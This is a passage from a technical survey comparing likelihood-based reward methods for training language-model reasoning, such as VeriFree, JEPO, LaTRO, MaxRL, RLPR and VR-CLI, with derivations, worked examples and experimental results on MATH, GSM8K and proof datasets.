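The reference-answer term also changes. Differentiating the logarithm of the average gives trace $i$ a weight of $p(z_i) / \sum_j p(z_j)$, so a trace that makes the answer more likely counts for more. These are VeriFree's weights, rescaled to add up to 1 for each question.

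The table compares the three rewards on the four traces. The tighter bound sums its terms instead of averaging them, so its figures are multiplied by four for comparison.

| $p(z)$ | Advantage, probability | Advantage, log-probability | Advantage, four-trace bound | Answer weight, probability | Answer weight, log-probability | Answer weight, four-trace bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 2.43 | 2.47 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.38 |
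| 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.64 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | −0.37 | −0.50 | −0.88 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | −0.49 | −3.57 | −1.12 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 |

The best trace has the largest advantage in magnitude under the probability reward, while the worst trace has the largest under the log-probability reward. A drop in probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the log-probability by 2.3, but a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers it by only 0.6. If the worst trace had a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, its advantage would fall to −8.18 under the log-probability reward and barely change under the probability reward.

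Tang and colleagues limit such extremes by dividing the advantages by their standard deviation and clipping the results to between −1 and 1. In the example, the log advantages would become roughly 1, 0.71, −0.22 and −1.

The four-trace bound behaves more like the probability reward. In a large group, its advantages approach $(p(z_i) - P)/P$ on the scale of the table, which is VeriFree's advantage divided by the marginal likelihood. This is because the bound takes the logarithm outside the average, which multiplies the whole update for a question by $1/P$ without changing how its traces compare with each other. Taking the logarithm inside the average would change that comparison.

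### LaTRO

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, had already trained models with a log-probability reward. Their method, Latent Reasoning Optimization (LaTRO), has the same two gradient terms as the simple version of JEPO, again with a constant weight of 1 on the reference-answer term and a leave-one-out baseline in the reasoning term. It also subtracts a penalty from the reward when a trace has become more likely than it was under the starting model:

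$$r(z) = \log p(z) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{\pi_0(z \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 1$, the objective is a lower bound on a different log-likelihood, where the starting model writes the trace and the trained model gives the answer. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ much lower, at 0.05 for GSM8K and 0.25 for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

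LaTRO was used to train three models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 16 traces per question. For comparison, the same models were fine-tuned on GSM8K's reference solutions, which LaTRO did not use. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K when the model always picks its most probable next token.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on reference solutions | LaTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 72.9 | 75.8 | 87.6 |
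| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 57.2 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 73.2 | 80.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, where the models started at 74% to 85%, LaTRO added between 0.2 and 1.6 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues kept whichever version of each model scored best on the test questions. They chose the fine-tuned models the same way, so LaTRO's large lead over fine-tuning on GSM8K would probably remain without this selection. But they did not compare LaTRO with a binary or probability reward, so their experiments do not show whether the logarithm helped.

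### How the logarithm reweights questions

For a single question, maximising $P$ and maximising $\log P$ lead to the same ideal policy, because the logarithm is an increasing function. With many questions, the two objectives weight the questions differently. The gradient of $\log P$ is the gradient of $P$ divided by $P$, so using $\log P$ multiplies the gradient by 100 for a question the model gets right 1% of the time and by 2 for one it gets right 50% of the time, which raises the harder question's relative weight by a factor of 50.

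The log-probability reward inside the average has a similar effect. If the answer has similar probabilities across the traces for a question, dividing the differences between those probabilities by $P$ gives approximately the differences between their logarithms.

The gradient of $P$ is usually small when $P$ is small, so a multiplier of 100 does not mean an update 100 times as large. Suppose again that each question has one adjustable number, the log-odds of a right answer. The gradient of $P$ is then $P(1-P)$, which is 0.0099 at 1% and 0.25 at 50%, so maximising $P$ gives the easier question an update about 25 times as large as the harder question's. The gradient of $\log P$ is $1-P$, which makes the harder question's update about twice as large as the easier one's.

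In their work on variational reasoning, Zhou and colleagues also note that, compared with maximum likelihood, training with a binary reward weights each question by the model's accuracy on it. They call this a bias toward easier questions.

The logarithm does not require a likelihood reward. Tajwar and colleagues, in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), apply it to ordinary binary rewards in a method called MaxRL. Their starting point is the expansion

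$$\log P = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-P)^k}{k}.$$

The chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-P)^k$, and one minus this is the question's pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. Maximising $\log P$ therefore means maximising a weighted sum of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. An ordinary binary reward maximises only the first term, pass@1.

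MaxRL sums the gradients of the correct replies and divides by the number of correct replies, whereas REINFORCE divides the same sum by the number of all replies. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, with $N$ replies per question, MaxRL's estimate exactly matches the first $N$ terms of the mixture. Sampling more replies therefore changes the objective, while under REINFORCE it only reduces the noise. In practice, MaxRL computes a reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the reply's reward and dividing the difference by that mean. If only one of sixteen replies is correct, that reply gets an advantage of 15, compared with 1 under RLOO and 3.87 under GRPO.

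The table gives the factor by which each objective multiplies the gradient of $P$.

| Objective | $P$ = 1% | $P$ = 50% | $P$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (REINFORCE, RLOO, VeriFree) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 10.1 | 2 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL, first 16 terms | 14.9 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Log-probability | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |

MaxRL falls well short of 100 for the hardest question because only 15% of groups of 16 attempts at it contain a success, and a group without one provides no training signal. A likelihood reward does not have this limit because it provides a signal in every group.

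*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. Its method maximises the log-probability that a reply's reward exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. The probability $p(z)$ is such a reward, but the paper's experiments cover other tasks, such as navigating mazes and speeding up code.

### Whether the reweighting is an improvement

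Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, doubt that any reweighting is better in principle. They show that several algorithms for binary rewards maximise the average of $h(P)$ over the questions, and differ only in which increasing function $h$ they use. For plain REINFORCE, $h(P) = P$. Sampling until the model has produced a fixed number of correct replies, then fine-tuning on those replies, corresponds exactly to $h(P) = \log P$.

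They see no reason to prefer any other function to $P$ itself. A flexible enough model would reach $P = 1$ on every question whichever function is used. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, neither of which is always best. They add that $\log P$ is a true maximum-likelihood objective only if each question has a single correct answer.

Tajwar and colleagues take the opposite view and call maximum likelihood the principled objective. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Davis and Recht's argument concerns the best possible policy, and they accept that the choice of function may affect the course of training. Language models don't reach $P = 1$ on every question, so the course of training largely determines the result.

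The clearest evidence that the choice between probability and log-probability matters comes from image classification, where a trainer can compute the exact log-likelihood. Starting from low accuracy, REINFORCE made almost no progress even with many samples per image. MaxRL came close to exact maximum-likelihood training once it had enough samples.

Tajwar and colleagues also trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four tests, MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to or higher than GRPO's. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test, its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's.

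The benefit of MaxRL can take time to appear. In an experiment that trained a model with 360 million parameters on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data, GRPO and RLOO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them only at about 30.

### JEPO against a binary reward on MATH

Tang and colleagues compared JEPO with a binary reward on MATH, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and four traces per question. The setup favoured the binary reward because the same verifier assigned the reward and graded the test. This verifier used a symbolic algebra program and accepted equivalent answers, while JEPO trained only on the exact reference string.

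With the 8-billion-parameter model, the binary reward gave the highest accuracy on the training questions, followed by the multi-trace bound and then the simple bound. But on the test questions, the multi-trace bound did about as well as the binary reward. Tang and colleagues suspect that the binary reward led to more overfitting. At 70 billion parameters, JEPO reached 70% test accuracy, modestly above the binary reward for roughly the same amount of computation.

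They also varied the number of traces in the bound from one to eight. With more traces, the model gained more accuracy for a given distance from its starting point, as the theory suggests. However, they added a penalty for badly formatted replies, and found that on MATH the reference-answer term worked better with a small weight than with the derived weight of 1, so these runs don't test the derived gradient alone.

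### Meta's comparison on short answers

The comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who are based mainly at Meta, also covered log-probability rewards. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter models, instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on MATH, DeepScaleR and two datasets with long answers, NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) and Alpaca (replies to general instructions).

The table below gives their results on short answers with 32 traces per question, averaged over two runs. Their binary reward was 100 for an exact match, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything the verifier could not parse. They also tested rewards that average over the tokens of the answer.

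Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always chooses the most probable next token, and sampled accuracy is its accuracy when it samples tokens from its own probabilities (a temperature of 1). Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the reference answer after one of its own traces. A perplexity of 2 means that the answer's tokens have a typical probability of one half, and a perplexity of 10 means one tenth.

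| Model, data and measure | Binary | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH, greedy | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 |
| Llama, MATH, sampled | 41.4 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama, MATH, perplexity | 13.9 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH, greedy | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen, MATH, sampled | 55.4 | 53.3 | 44.2 |
| Qwen, MATH, perplexity | 8.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR, greedy | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 |
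| Llama, DeepScaleR, sampled | 28.5 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR, perplexity | 16.9 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR, greedy | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR, sampled | 38.6 | 36.8 | 25.8 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR, perplexity | 34.9 | 15.3 | 1.8 |

The three rewards produced similar greedy accuracy. With 32 traces per question, the log-probability reward scored 37.9% for Qwen on DeepScaleR and the binary reward scored 38.3%, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood variant beat the binary reward with 32 traces. The two binary runs for Qwen on DeepScaleR differed enough from each other that this order means little. With four traces per question, the log-probability reward scored lower than the binary reward in three of the four cases.

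The differences are much larger on the other two measures. Sampled accuracy was 7 to 13 points lower after training with log-probability than with the binary reward, but perplexity fell to between 1.6 and 2.3. This was lower than with supervised fine-tuning on bare answers from the same data (2.0 to 2.7), so the reasoning did help the models predict the answers. The binary reward could even raise perplexity, as it did for Qwen on DeepScaleR, from 13.1 before training to 34.9.

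A model can have good greedy accuracy, poor sampled accuracy and low perplexity at the same time. Suppose, for example, that the reasoning leaves two candidate answers, and that the first is right in 60% of such cases. The probability reward is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the first answer, which earns 0.6 on average. Splitting the probability 60 to 40 would earn only 0.52. The log-probability reward is highest at exactly that split. Putting all the probability on the first answer would give an infinite loss, because the right answer would have zero probability in 40% of cases.

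Both policies have a greedy accuracy of 60%. The one that splits its probability has a sampled accuracy of only 52%, but it always gives the right answer some probability. Kwiatkowski and colleagues interpret their results similarly, saying that the log-probability reward teaches a model not to be confidently wrong.

Their measurements also show the gap in Jensen's inequality. For Llama on MATH, they estimated the reference answer's per-token log-probability, first from single traces and then from the average probability over 32 traces. The two estimates were −1.97 and −1.32 after training with the probability reward, and −0.79 and −0.68 after training with log-probability. The smaller gap means that the answer's probability varied less from trace to trace in the log-trained model.

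Kwiatkowski and colleagues included JEPO in the runs with four traces. Its greedy accuracy did not differ strongly from that of the log-probability reward, so they concluded that its extra complexity was not worthwhile. In sampled accuracy, however, JEPO beat the log-probability reward in all four cases, by 3.5 to 6.2 points, with somewhat higher perplexity. This fits the mathematics, because the multi-trace bound treats the traces for one question more like the probability reward does. Tang and colleagues likewise found that the multi-trace bound did better than the simple bound on MATH. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the log-probability reward's weak results in that study to sampling at temperature 1.

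### Long answers and the disappearing trace

The probability reward works poorly when answers are long. If a proof has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one third, the whole proof has a probability of about $10^{-95}$, so both the reward and the weight on the reference-answer term are practically zero. The log-probability, by contrast, is about −220 and rises by about 2 if each token becomes 1% more likely.

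No verifier could grade the long answers, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the likelihood rewards with supervised fine-tuning, using four traces per question. The table shows perplexity (lower is better).

| Model and data | Before training | Probability | Log-probability | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
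| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

Training with the probability reward did not improve the models on proofs. On Alpaca, one model improved slightly and the other got worse.

The log-probability reward matched supervised fine-tuning almost exactly, but only by eliminating the reasoning. Llama's traces on NuminaProof shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, and Qwen's from 226 to about 5, including the formatting tokens. On Alpaca, the traces ended at 14 to 17 tokens. With so little text between the question and the answer, the method had in effect become supervised fine-tuning. JEPO's traces also collapsed, though Llama's were still about 34 tokens long on proofs.

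On MATH and DeepScaleR, the log-probability reward also shortened the traces early in training, but their length later recovered, ending at roughly 300 to 530 tokens depending on the model and dataset. The binary and probability rewards caused no such dip on these datasets.

### Why the traces shrank

Kwiatkowski and colleagues have a good explanation for the initial drop. They took 100 questions from each of MATH and NuminaProof, sampled 1,000 traces per question from the untrained Llama model, and measured the correlation between a trace's length and the log-probability of the reference answer after it. Within a question, the log-probability tended to be lower after longer traces on both datasets. Since the advantage compares traces for the same question, the early updates favour short ones. On MATH, the correlation between length and the plain probability was slightly positive, which is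 consistent with length not dipping under that reward.

This does not explain why the traces recovered on short answers but not on long ones. Useful long traces may take longer to learn, because a single reward for hundreds of tokens gives little information about which of them helped. Short traces would then do better at first, and long ones would catch up later. But this doesn't explain the difference between the log-probability and probability rewards on MATH. If this were the reason, Kwiatkowski and colleagues would also expect that forcing the model to keep its traces would have helped.

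They also suggest that a model can do some of its reasoning internally while writing a long answer, but has little room to do so in an answer of a few tokens. They did not test this idea, but propose testing it on datasets with answers of intermediate length.

The trace itself may also have made the reference answer harder to predict. Before training, the models predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after their own trace. On GSM8K, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made the correct answer much more likely in all three of their untrained models. A page of proof does not follow from a rough plan as directly as the final answer to a word problem follows from good working.

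### Remedies that failed, and a longer run

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to preserve the traces by strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In other runs, they reduced the reward for every token by which a trace fell short of a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens. Both measures kept the traces longer, but the models then predicted the reference answers less well.

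To get the model used to answering after a trace, they also sampled traces from the starting model, appended the reference proofs, and fine-tuned the model with the loss computed only on the proof tokens. When they then trained this model with the log-probability rewards or JEPO, its traces still shortened but settled at around 100 to 200 tokens. Its perplexity was close to that of supervised fine-tuning but no better.

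Tang and colleagues got a better result on proofs. Their 8- and 70-billion-parameter models predicted unseen proofs better after training with JEPO than after supervised fine-tuning for the same number of passes through the data, and the advantage persisted as training continued. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, those runs were about ten times as long as their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The models were also larger, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show how much of the improvement came from model size and how much from longer training. Both groups measured only how well the models predicted the reference proofs, so neither showed that the trained models write correct proofs more often.

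## Keeping, shrinking or removing the reference-answer term

The derivations so far give the reference-answer term a weight of $p(z)$ in VeriFree and a weight of 1 in LaTRO and the simple version of JEPO, but a trainer can choose another weight. Tang and colleagues made it adjustable and tried values including 0.01 and 0, and two other methods, VR-CLI and RLPR, leave the term out. The weight determines how strongly a model learns to write the reference answer after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

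### How hard each weight pushes

If the reference answer's log-odds are again the only adjustable number after each trace, the push is the weight times $1-p$. The table gives this product for the four traces from the earlier examples. The figures for JEPO's multi-trace bound are again multiplied by four to put them on the same scale.

| $p(z)$ | Weight $p(z)$ | Multi-trace bound | Weight 1 | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0 |
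|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0 |

When the reference-answer term has a constant weight, worse reasoning traces produce larger updates toward the reference answer. Reducing that weight from 1 to 0.01 makes each of these updates a hundred times smaller, but the worst traces still produce the largest ones.

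The multi-trace bound resembles VeriFree here, except that its weights add up to the same total however bad the traces are. Suppose all four traces give the reference answer a probability of 0.01. VeriFree's push toward that answer is then about 0.01 after each trace, while the push in both versions of JEPO is 0.99. All the advantages in such a group are zero, so the reasoning term has no effect and the model learns only the answer.

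In a real model, the same weights serve every trace, and a push after one trace also affects what the model writes after others.

### Seven apples and an answer of six

Zhou and colleagues object to the constant weight. In their example, the right answer is 6 but the model's trace ends with a total of 7 apples. JEPO and LaTRO would still train the model to write 6 after that trace, teaching it to give answers that contradict its reasoning. VeriFree would hardly do so, because 6 is very unlikely after such a trace. Zhou and colleagues only hypothesize that this causes harm. Their ablations tested the baseline, the cut between trace and answer, and the use of several equivalent answers, but not this weight.

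The arithmetic is correct, as the table shows, but the practice does harm only if a low $p(z)$ usually indicates bad reasoning. There is some evidence that it does. While Zhou and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model, the average $p(z)$ correlated with accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 0.82. That correlation is across stages of training, though, whereas the argument is about different traces for the same question. Yu and colleagues compared replies to the same question and found that a related reward agreed well with human judgments of which replies were correct.

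But the reference answer can also be improbable after a sound trace, because the trace leads to a different wording of the same answer. After a trace that ends in 1.6, the string "8/5" may have a probability of only 0.01. With a constant weight, the model then learns a harmless convention, which it would learn much more slowly with VeriFree.

The model must also learn a general tendency to disregard its own conclusions, rather than one fact about one question. Language models already have this tendency to some extent. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites Paul and colleagues, who measured how much intermediate steps influence the final answer and found that models do not use those steps reliably.

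Reinforcement learning can worsen the mismatch between reasoning and answers even without a constant-weight reference-answer term. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this mismatch grew in models that read both images and text when GRPO rewarded them only for correct outcomes. A binary reward reinforces the whole reply whenever the answer is right. If the correct answer is 6 and the model counts 7 apples in its reasoning but then writes 6, the reply still gets full reward.

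A model that answers correctly after bad reasoning also gives the reasoning term less to work with. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) calculates the average GRPO advantage of a trace with incorrect reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of traces with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after such a trace, and $\beta$ the chance of a right answer after incorrect reasoning. In a large group, the result simplifies to

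$$-\frac{p_c(\alpha - \beta)}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}, \qquad m = p_c\,\alpha + (1-p_c)\,\beta,$$

where $m$ is the overall success rate. If half the traces are correct, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, an incorrect trace has an average advantage of −0.8. If training on reference answers raised $\beta$ to 0.7, the figure would shrink to −0.25, and at $\beta = 0.9$ the model would have no incentive to reason correctly.

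The reasoning term counters this because its log-probability reward penalises the worst traces most heavily, so the model should soon write fewer of them. This protection fails on questions where every trace is about equally bad, since the advantages are then close to zero. A constant weight on the reference-answer term is therefore most likely to teach the model to answer without reasoning when the questions are hardest.

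The results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the damage is limited when answers are short. In their log-probability runs with 32 traces per question, greedy accuracy on new MATH questions was about three times that of models fine-tuned on bare answers, which was 14.4% for Llama and 18.3% for Qwen. If the constant weight in these runs had taught the models to bypass their reasoning, accuracy should have fallen towards those lower figures.

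After this training, the answer's probability varied less from trace to trace. The models may have relied less on their traces, or the traces may have become more consistent. Accuracy and likelihood can't distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test would be to give the trained models traces that end in a wrong number and count how often they still write the reference answer, on both training questions and new ones.

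### Memorised answers

A constant weight might also do harm by making the model memorise the training answers. Wrong labels are a good way to detect this, because correct reasoning rarely leads to a wrong reference answer.

Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, studied a family of objectives that includes this case. They multiply each question's gradient by $P^{-q}$, where $P$ is the marginal likelihood of the reference answer and $q$ ranges from 0 to 1. Setting $q = 0$ gives VeriFree's gradient, and $q = 1$ gives the gradient of JEPO's multi-trace bound.

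A high $q$ helps a model that almost never finds the answer. Under continuous training on one question, $P$ grows at a rate proportional to $P^{2-q}$ if the length of the gradient of $\log P$ stays roughly constant. Raising $P$ from 1 in 10,000 to one half then takes about 10,000 units of time at $q = 0$, 35 at $q = 0.75$ and 8.5 at $q = 1$. VeriFree's lower variance doesn't shorten this time, which depends on the average gradient. On three question-answering datasets, Lin and Ie found that their method got small models past this stage with a high enough $q$, while GRPO failed entirely.

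The same multiplier speeds up the learning of wrong answers. When Lin and Ie corrupted 20% of the labels in FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, training with $q = 1$ lost 6 to 7 points and training with $q = 0.75$ lost less than one. This is good evidence of memorisation at $q = 1$. However, $q$ scales the reasoning term and the reference-answer term together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the memorisation each term causes.

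In a comparison also from 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspected that the reference-answer term might be overpowering the reasoning term on long proofs, but they did not vary its weight.

### Turning the term down in JEPO

Tang and colleagues varied the weight of JEPO's reference-answer term by multiplying it by a coefficient, $\beta_{\text{sup}}$, and left the rest of the method unchanged. This isolates the term's effect, which comparisons between methods cannot do. A coefficient of 1 does not reproduce the derived gradient exactly, because they also rescale and clip the advantages in the reasoning term.

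On MATH, coefficients between 0 and 0.01 tended to work best, a result Tang and colleagues describe in words. They speculate that a large coefficient trains the model to produce the reference answer in any context, even after a poor trace, and so leads to more overfitting than a binary reward does. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar objection.

The explanation is plausible, but the starting models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the MATH training questions. Tang and colleagues give this as the reason rewards were higher on those questions than on the test set. So some of the gap between training and test performance existed before the reference-answer term had any effect.

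For longer answers, they found the opposite. A coefficient of about 1 was important on Numina, a harder set of math problems, many with whole expressions as answers, and on Numina-proof, where the reference is an entire proof. In the proof experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, reducing the coefficient to 0.01 made the model learn much more slowly, as measured by the likelihood of unseen reference proofs. With a coefficient of 0, the likelihood also seemed to level off at a lower value.

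Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the trace contains. For a short mathematics problem, the trace contains the worked solution, and the model can take its answer from the end. For a proof, the trace is usually a high-level outline, and the model still has to write the proof, which the reference-answer term trains it to do.

In a small calculation with the same four traces, all are equally likely, and the model has one adjustable number for how often it writes each trace and another for the answer's log-odds after that trace. For a small step along VeriFree's gradient, 86% of the gain in expected reward comes from choosing better traces and 14% from the reference-answer term. If the answer had a probability of 0.5 after all four traces, no trace would be better than another, and the whole gain would come from the reference-answer term.

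Proofs seem to be closer to the second case. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the log-probability of reference proofs for a Llama model that still wrote traces of about 470 tokens, because the probability reward had taught it almost nothing. The average was −1.286 per token when they used single traces and −1.285 when they first averaged the probability over 32 traces. On MATH, the corresponding gap was 0.65 per token. Choosing a different trace therefore made little difference to how well the model predicted each token of a proof. (This was a 3-billion-parameter model, and the outlines written by a 70-billion-parameter model may be more useful.)

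A weakness of the proof experiment, however, is that it measures success by likelihood, which the reference-answer term directly increases. Removing the term would likely slow progress on that measure even if the model's proofs were just as good.

In Tang and colleagues' results on Numina, accuracy and the likelihood of the reference answers did not always improve together. The rule-based verifier cannot check the answers to about 40% of the test questions, so a language model judged answers that the verifier had rejected. Training the 70-billion-parameter model with a binary reward made it more accurate but did not make the reference answers in the test set more likely. JEPO improved both measures, and its accuracy levelled off slightly higher than with the binary reward when answers accepted by the judge counted as correct.

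Another version switches between the two methods. If at least one sampled reply to a question passes the verifier, the trainer uses the binary reward. If none does, the binary reward provides no signal, so the trainer uses the full JEPO update, which learns directly from the reference answer. This version did about as well as the binary reward on answers the verifier could check, and it shared JEPO's advantage under the more lenient grading. The questions trained with JEPO include those on which every trace is bad, where the risk of memorisation is highest, but also many whose answers the verifier can't recognise.

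### VR-CLI and a frozen scorer

Another option is to have one model write the reasoning and a separate, fixed model assign the probability. Gurung and Lapata (2025) did this for novels in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, using a method they call Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement (VR-CLI).

The task is to write the next chapter of a book, given a sketch of the whole story, a summary so far, character descriptions, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The policy reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A copy of the model, frozen at the start of training, then measures how well it can predict the real next chapter with and without the plan. If $a$ is the plan and $\text{PPL}$ is the frozen model's perplexity, the improvement in per cent is

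$$I = 100 \left[1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x, a)}{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}\right].$$

A plan that improves perplexity by less than 0.05% earns no reward. Above that, the reward is 0.5, rising to 0.9 at an improvement of 1% and to 1 at 2%. The thresholds are low because useful plans were rare at first. Before training, plans from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model worsened perplexity by 0.06% on average.

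In VR-CLI, a fixed model scores the answer, so the reward doesn't depend on the weights being trained. Its gradient with respect to those weights is zero, which leaves no reference-answer term to drop. Tang and colleagues compare VR-CLI to the reasoning part of JEPO and say that VR-CLI only partially optimises the marginal likelihood. That is true of JEPO with $\beta_{\text{sup}} = 0$, where the model being trained also scores the answer. But VR-CLI trains a model to write plans that help the fixed model, and the reasoning term is the complete policy gradient for that objective. The proof ablation therefore doesn't test VR-CLI itself.

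Freezing the scorer prevents the policy from earning reward by memorising the chapters. Memorisation was a concern because the training set had only 22 books, and Gurung and Lapata found that fine-tuning directly on the chapters quickly led to overfitting. The disadvantage is that the frozen model, which also wrote the chapters for evaluation, never gets better at using a plan. Human readers still preferred the chapters based on the trained policy's plans on almost every criterion.

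However, a frozen scorer doesn't guarantee good reasoning. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) found a lot of repetition in traces trained with this objective. To reduce it, the paper measures how much the same plan helps predict a random chapter from a different book, and subtracts a weighted version of that improvement from the reward. This penalises general advice that would suit any chapter, and the trained plans became more varied.

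### RLPR and the sampled answer

RLPR, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses the trained model as its own scorer. Its reward is based on the average probability of the reference answer's tokens, and its published gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z, y}\Big[\hat{r}(z) \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big)\Big].$$

This formula has the same form as the policy gradient for a binary reward. Its second part contains the model's sampled answer $y$, where VeriFree has the reference answer $y^*$. The formula also treats the reward $\hat{r}(z)$ as a fixed number, although the reward changes with the model's weights.

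At first sight, the sampled answer seems to take over the role of the reference answer. But the reward is the same whichever answer the model samples, because the trainer replaces that answer with the reference before calculating the probabilities. The average over sampled answers is then

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\hat{r}(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] = \hat{r}(z) \cdot 0 = 0,$$

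for the same reason that a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged. With a binary reward, by contrast, right and wrong answers earn different rewards, so the term doesn't cancel.

For example, suppose a trace has an advantage of 0.70 and the model gives the right answer after it 90% of the time. When the model gives the right answer, the update raises that answer's log-odds by 0.70 × 0.1, or 0.07. When it gives a wrong answer, the update lowers the right answer's log-odds by 0.70 × 0.9, or 0.63, because it reinforces the wrong answer as if it had earned the reward. Right answers are nine times as common, so the two effects cancel exactly on average.

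On average, RLPR's published gradient is thus equivalent to giving the reference-answer term a weight of 0, and the sampled answer adds only noise. RLPR makes four updates per batch with clipping, so this equivalence is exact for the first update and approximate for the other three.

### Treating the reward as a constant

The difference between the two gradients can come down to a single term in the training code. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write the function to maximise as

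$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\operatorname{sg}\big(R_\theta(z) - c\big) \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + R_\theta(z)\Big],$$

where $c$ is a baseline and $\operatorname{sg}$, for stop-gradient, tells the software to treat what is inside the brackets as a constant. The first part produces the reasoning term. The reward then appears a second time without the stop-gradient, and differentiating it produces the reference-answer term. If the programmer leaves out this second appearance, the model trains only on the reasoning term, and no error message will reveal the omission.

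The shortened update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward. If every trace gives the reference answer a probability of 0.3, all the advantages are zero and training stops, even though the model could still learn to give that answer more often. In the four-trace example, the model can at best learn to always write the trace that gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9, for an expected reward of 0.9. In a language model these probabilities aren't fixed, because changing how the model reasons also changes how it answers. But the shortened update doesn't directly train the model to draw the right conclusion from its own trace.

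Stopping the gradient can also be useful, particularly when the reward subtracts one of the model's own probabilities. RLPR subtracts the reference answer's score without any reasoning, so that the reward reflects only what the reasoning trace adds. If the trainer differentiated the whole reward, the model could increase it by making the reference answer less likely without reasoning.

*Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) rewards each reasoning step for how much it raises the log-probability of the answer. To avoid this problem, it applies a stop-gradient to the log-probability before the step but not to the one after it, so the model can improve its score only by making the answer more likely after the step. RLPR also avoids the problem, but it does so by treating the entire reward as fixed, which removes the reference-answer term.

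RLPR's lead over VeriFree in Yu and colleagues' experiments is weak evidence against the term, because the two methods also differ in how they combine token probabilities, whether they subtract the score without reasoning, and which questions they filter out during training. The main comparison also used different training questions and different numbers of updates per batch for each method. Yu and colleagues removed those last two differences in a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, and RLPR still did better, but the other differences remained. Comparing scores across papers is even less reliable because different graders give the same verifier-free method different scores, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out.

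## Smoothing the reward over the words of the answer

VeriFree multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, while RLPR averages them. The choice hardly matters for a one-word answer, but it can affect whether the model learns anything when the answer is a paragraph.

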